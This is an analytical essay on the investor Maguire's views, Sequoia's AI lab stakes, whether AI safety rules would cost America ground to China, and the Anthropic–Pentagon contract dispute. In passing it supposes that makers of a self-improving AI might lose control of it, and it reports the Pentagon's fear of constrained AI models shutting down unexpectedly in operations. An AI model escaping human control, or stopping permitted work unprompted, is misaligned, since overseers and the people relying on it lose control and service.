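American dynamism began as the name of an investment practice at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that competes with Sequoia. Katherine Boyle, a partner there, defined it in January 2022 as technologists building companies that support the national interest. *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022) lists the fields the firm considers suitable, from defense and manufacturing to housing and education. By March 2025 the practice had a dedicated $600 million fund.

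In *Building American Dynamism*, Boyle (2022) argues that America's public institutions have failed while its technology companies have stayed vigorous. Her first example is the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which turned Maguire against Biden. She thinks venture capitalists are better than officials at taking risks and judging results, and she contrasts about $1 trillion invested in American startups over two decades with $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan. The comparison proves little, because investors can choose promising companies while armies have to fight where governments send them.

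She wants government to become a better customer. Many of her companies sell to the state, and she writes that "Washington and Silicon Valley are going to have to become friends." She takes no position on AI regulation in her essay, although others at her firm have since taken up AI policy. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect open tools to become the cornerstone of AI development worldwide. They are more hopeful about open models than Maguire is.

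### How Maguire compares

| | e/acc | American dynamism | Maguire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of progress | More intelligence in the universe, human or not | American renewal | Security of America and its allies |
| Role of government | Leave markets to adapt | Buy from startups | Buy steadily for a decade |
| Who should build | Many competitors | Startups serving the nation | A few vertically integrated companies |
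| AI regulation | Opposes overregulation | No position in the founding essay | Objected in 2024 to rules on open-source AI |

Maguire is much closer to American dynamism than to e/acc. He shares its interest in weapons and factories, and he too wants the Pentagon to buy from younger companies. The main difference is that he includes allies, especially Israel, while Boyle writes only about America.

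He shares e/acc's dislike of some AI rules and its hope of industry beyond Earth, but for different reasons. He objected to regulating open-source AI because it would drive talented founders abroad. Someone who cares only about the growth of intelligence has no reason to mind where those founders work. He also wants a strong military and a decade of planned public spending, which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's distrust of top-down control.

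He doesn't appear to have used either label for himself. Neither is in his profile on Sequoia's website or in the summaries of his TBPN interviews, though he may have used one in a post on X. He has backed SpaceX, which Boyle names as a model company, but people of every political view have bought its shares, so his investments don't show whether either label fits him.

### His place within Sequoia

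Sequoia's $10 billion commitment of August 2026 combines Maguire's two main interests, AI and the industries AI will need. TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the firm raised the money for its growth and expansion funds, so Sequoia will presumably spread it over many companies rather than make the single bet the headlines suggested. Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, who took over from Roelof Botha in late 2025, are leading the strategy. Maguire had argued for hardware years earlier, so he may have influenced them, but the published accounts don't credit him with the plan.

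Sequoia owns shares in all three of the labs he named as winners:

- **OpenAI:** Sequoia first invested in 2021 and joined several later rounds, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).
- **xAI:** Sequoia joined a $6 billion round in May 2024 that valued the company at $24 billion. Newcomer and Renbarger (2024), in *Sequoia's Elon Play*, add that investors in X, including Sequoia, were together due to receive a quarter of xAI. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI. In early 2026 Maguire told Sourcery that Sequoia had put about $1.2 billion into SpaceX and that its stake was worth about $12 billion.
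- **Anthropic:** Sequoia bought in at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. Three months later it put in more than $2 billion at $965 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026).

The Anthropic purchases are the best evidence so far for Maguire's prediction that investors were undervaluing model companies. Sequoia had turned down a stake at a far lower price under Botha, who doubted that such companies were worth what they asked. Anthropic's shares then rose 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*. High share prices show that investors now agree with Maguire, but the labs have yet to prove they can keep the profits he expects.

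His colleagues don't all share his view of where those profits will go. In January 2026 Grady appeared on TBPN with another partner, and TBPN Digest's *Ravi Gupta announces new company while staying at Sequoia* (2026) summarizes the firm's thesis as "lasting value lies in applications." Maguire also expects applications to matter, but he thinks the model companies will take much of the profit from them. Sequoia has invested in both applications and models, including three competing labs, so it can do well even if one of its partners is wrong.

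## Would AI safety regulation cost America ground to China?

Maguire doesn't appear to have answered this question in public. His one recorded objection to AI rules, in his 2024 essay, was that regulating open-source AI would drive founders abroad, not that it would help China. He seems to have said nothing publicly about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, or about the attempts in 2025 and 2026 to override state AI laws with a federal one. He also doesn't seem to have commented on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

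Maguire's political allies have been more vocal than he has. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", while critics call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. Maguire may well agree with the administration, but there is no statement from him to cite.

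### The argument and the people who made it

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that Chinese dominance of AI was the greatest risk the technology poses and that America should develop it as fast as possible. Opponents of SB 1047 used a narrower version of this argument against the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned that the bill would "undermine America's global leadership in AI". Its main objection was that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. It also objected to the fees that would fund a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which legislators later dropped from the bill.

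Investors also opposed the bill. Martin Casado, who leads AI investing at Andreessen Horowitz, claimed there was "massive public outcry" against it, according to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill*, but polls cited by the bill's backers showed that most Californians supported it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wrote of technology companies and venture capitalists that "we should not confuse their interests with the public's interest."

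The argument needs four premises:

1. AI will decide which country is the most powerful.
2. China is close behind America.
3. Safety rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
4. China wouldn't slow down in step.

Maguire's case for American drones gives some support to the first and the last. He believes that technology decides wars and that China would exploit American weakness, and anyone he persuades of this will doubt that Beijing would slow down voluntarily. But his case doesn't show how good China's AI models are, because the figure he relies on is China's share of drone manufacturing. It also doesn't show how much a safety test would burden OpenAI.

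### Does AI decide national power?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to AI safety, addressed the whole argument in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the competition into computing power, the models that companies train with it, and applications such as robots and weapons. America leads in computing power and therefore in models, but China is most likely to win in applications because it already builds and installs hardware faster. Alexander thinks Beijing plans to accept somewhat weaker models for about ten years while it learns to make advanced chips and puts the models it has into factories and drones.

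Maguire's warning about drones is about applications. A better chatbot wouldn't have replaced Ukraine's cheap drones, most of which people steer. If future wars resemble the war in Ukraine, America's weak point is its factories, and a law that makes Anthropic test whether its models could help people make biological weapons hardly affects those factories.

Having the best model matters far more if AI can soon improve itself until it greatly exceeds human ability. The first country to build such an AI might make its rival's drones irrelevant. Alexander takes this possibility seriously and thinks most Chinese leaders don't, since they seem content to follow a year or two behind. But the scenario that makes the race most urgent also makes cutting corners most dangerous, because the makers of an AI that powerful might lose control of it. Safety rules are meant to reduce that risk.

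### How far behind is China?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American models on the market. The gap can't be reduced to a single number, because Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months covered only cyber capabilities and Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks. The leading American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparisons of released models understate their lead.

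In 2025, Alexander estimated the gap at one to two years, reasoning that America had about ten times as much computing power. The premise that China is close behind is therefore stronger now. A small lead is also easier to lose. If America is six months ahead, a three-month delay uses up half of its lead, while two years ago the same delay might have used up an eighth.

Still, China caught up while Washington imposed almost no binding safety rules on AI developers. The more likely causes are smuggled chips, stolen or published techniques, Chinese engineering and distillation, and repealing safety laws wouldn't stop any of them.

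### What would the rules cost?

Alexander begins his estimate with the requirements of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two most discussed safety bills of 2025, and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. Companies couldn't punish employees who report violations. They would also have to check whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government if so. None of the requirements he lists would make a company wait for official permission.

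He then estimated the cost of testing. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, spend an estimated $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed that a large company would spend $25 million. He expected a model of the GPT-6 generation to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next.

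If training costs 2% more, a company can afford only a model about 2% smaller, and a tenfold American lead shrinks to 9.8-fold. The table extends his calculation, using his assumption that a tenfold lead equals 12 to 24 months. It also assumes that each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead.

| Change | America's lead in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 safety bills (1% of training cost) | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
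| The bills plus audits and chip tracking (2%) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules costing 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Rules that double the cost | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row comes from projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Astral Codex Ten. In these projections, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China during 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

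Alexander says some opponents of safety rules bring up the race with China only when it suits them. His main example is David Sacks, who as Trump's AI adviser opposed safety regulation and also worked to loosen the export controls. He says industry leaders similarly invoke China to avoid regulation and then sell it their best technology. These people could still be right about regulation despite their inconsistency. But anyone who fears losing ground to China has far more reason to worry about chips than about safety tests, and Alexander's numbers would have to be wrong by a factor of about 80 for safety tests to matter more.

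Supporters of chip sales answer that China will have less reason to develop its own chips if it can buy American ones. But if China reasons about American chips as Maguire does about drone parts, it would likely keep developing its own anyway.

### Where the estimate is weakest

Alexander bases his 1% figure on a few private conversations, and he converts delay into money, which can hide the time lost. A lab that has to hold back a finished model for a month loses a month even if waiting costs little, and that is at least five times the loss the table gives for rules costing 2%. The harm depends heavily on whether the lab can use the model internally while it waits, because a delay to customers hurts revenue but need not stop research.

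Delays could also accumulate. Labs now use their models to help build the next ones, so time lost on one generation may carry over to the next. If safety rules slowed American progress by 2% for five years, America would lose about five weeks. At 10%, it would lose six months, which may be its whole lead. So the argument doesn't fail for every rule, and the difference between a light rule and a heavy one is worth arguing about.

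Opponents also worry that light rules will grow into heavy ones. Alexander concedes that campaigners usually begin with small requests, and that laws strict enough to slow American AI substantially may eventually come, perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage. He thinks that is a reason to oppose those laws when someone proposes them. His opponents could fairly reply that an agency is hard to abolish and that its staff will look for more to do. Alexander also argues that governments overreact after disasters, as they did with aviation after the September 11 attacks, so a modest law that prevents one AI disaster could spare the industry a much harsher law later.

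The burden on small companies is a stronger objection than his 1% suggests, because the percentage is that low only when the training budget is enormous. Testing that costs $25 million would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 25% to the cost of a $100 million one. Legislators can avoid most of this burden by exempting smaller developers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations to train, which left out the vast majority of startups, according to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters. A company just over such a threshold would still pay proportionally far more than OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models face a further difficulty, because they can't withdraw a model or add safeguards to it once other people have copies. This difficulty is closest to Maguire's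 own complaint, and a law could address it by limiting developers' duties to the copies they control.

Some AI laws do seem likely to hurt America as opponents fear, but they aren't safety laws in the sense used here. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks such duties would scare small organizations away from using AI at all, which would weaken America in applications, where China is strongest. Someone who shares Maguire's worries about Chinese industry has more reason to oppose a law like Colorado's than one like SB 53.

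Safety rules might even help America compete. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, though the effect may be small because a company can comply by honestly describing weak security. Requiring chips to report their location looks more useful, since it would make them harder to smuggle, and the Institute for Progress figures imply that smuggling alone cuts America's advantage by two-thirds.

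### Would China slow down too?

China already regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Trump opposed the idea of regulation but China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). Clark's company wants regulation, so he has an interest in making this comparison.

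These rules show that a country can make AI companies seek approval and still catch up. They are weaker evidence that China would match American safety laws, because the Chinese rules are mainly meant to control what citizens read, and they exempt research that doesn't reach the public. China's official guidance discusses the possibility that people lose control of AI, but it isn't binding.

Beijing's policy could change, and people outside the top leadership may help to change it. Matt Sheehan, who traces how Chinese AI regulations come about, told the Center for Humane Technology that many different people constantly feed ideas into the political system, often without close direction from officials. Alexander hopes that American safety laws would strengthen those in China who want similar ones, which is possible but unproven.

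It is safest to assume that China would not slow down if America did. That rules out a unilateral American pause, which few people propose. Even Pause AI, among the most extreme campaign groups, mainly wants a treaty that China would also sign. Alexander admits that a treaty might still favor China, which could keep improving its chips while both countries stopped training models. But if a rule delays America by only days, China doesn't need to adopt it too. Sebastian Mallaby argues in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that Washington wants to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly conflict. Quick, cheap testing is one of the few policies that might serve the first two aims together without much harm to the third.

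### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the conflict between safety limits and national security became real, although the limits came from a company's contract, not a law. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first major AI lab to agree to work on classified American military networks. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon ordered that "any lawful use" language be put into all AI contracts within 180 days, according to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026). Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

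According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law doesn't account for what AI can do. Defense officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. Their deeper objection was to a private company deciding what the military may lawfully do. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers that concern legitimate. Commanders do need to know that a tool will work when they order its use.

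At the end of February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Hours later OpenAI signed a deal to replace Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his contract also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If he described it correctly, the Pentagon could accept those limits, and the dispute was more about who would enforce them and how publicly Anthropic had resisted.

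Anthropic's largest backers kept quiet. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). One investor feared that speaking up would inflame the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence, so the silence doesn't prove disapproval. Two investors, the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq, privately contacted others to look for a solution, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026).

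The six investors who spoke to Mathews disagreed with one another. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but made the race argument, saying that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Neither article quotes anyone from Sequoia, which had bought its stake that February. Maguire had a second reason for discretion, at least later in the year, because Emil Michael, the official who argued with Amodei over the contract, set up the Pentagon board on which Maguire sits.

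The contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time, but the blacklisting threatened the company's sales to every military supplier. The blacklisting was also risky for the Pentagon. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Rinehart writes that the operation depended heavily on Anthropic's technology. He adds that the Pentagon labeled the company a risk after only 53 of the 180 days it had set, and had dropped testing requirements that might have shown whether the models suited its purposes. Albergotti thinks destroying Anthropic would set back national security and do nothing to keep America ahead of China. Both are persuasive on this point. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI without trying to cut a leading American lab off from its other customers.

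The courts have split. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The administration wasn't fully united, but a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

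On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
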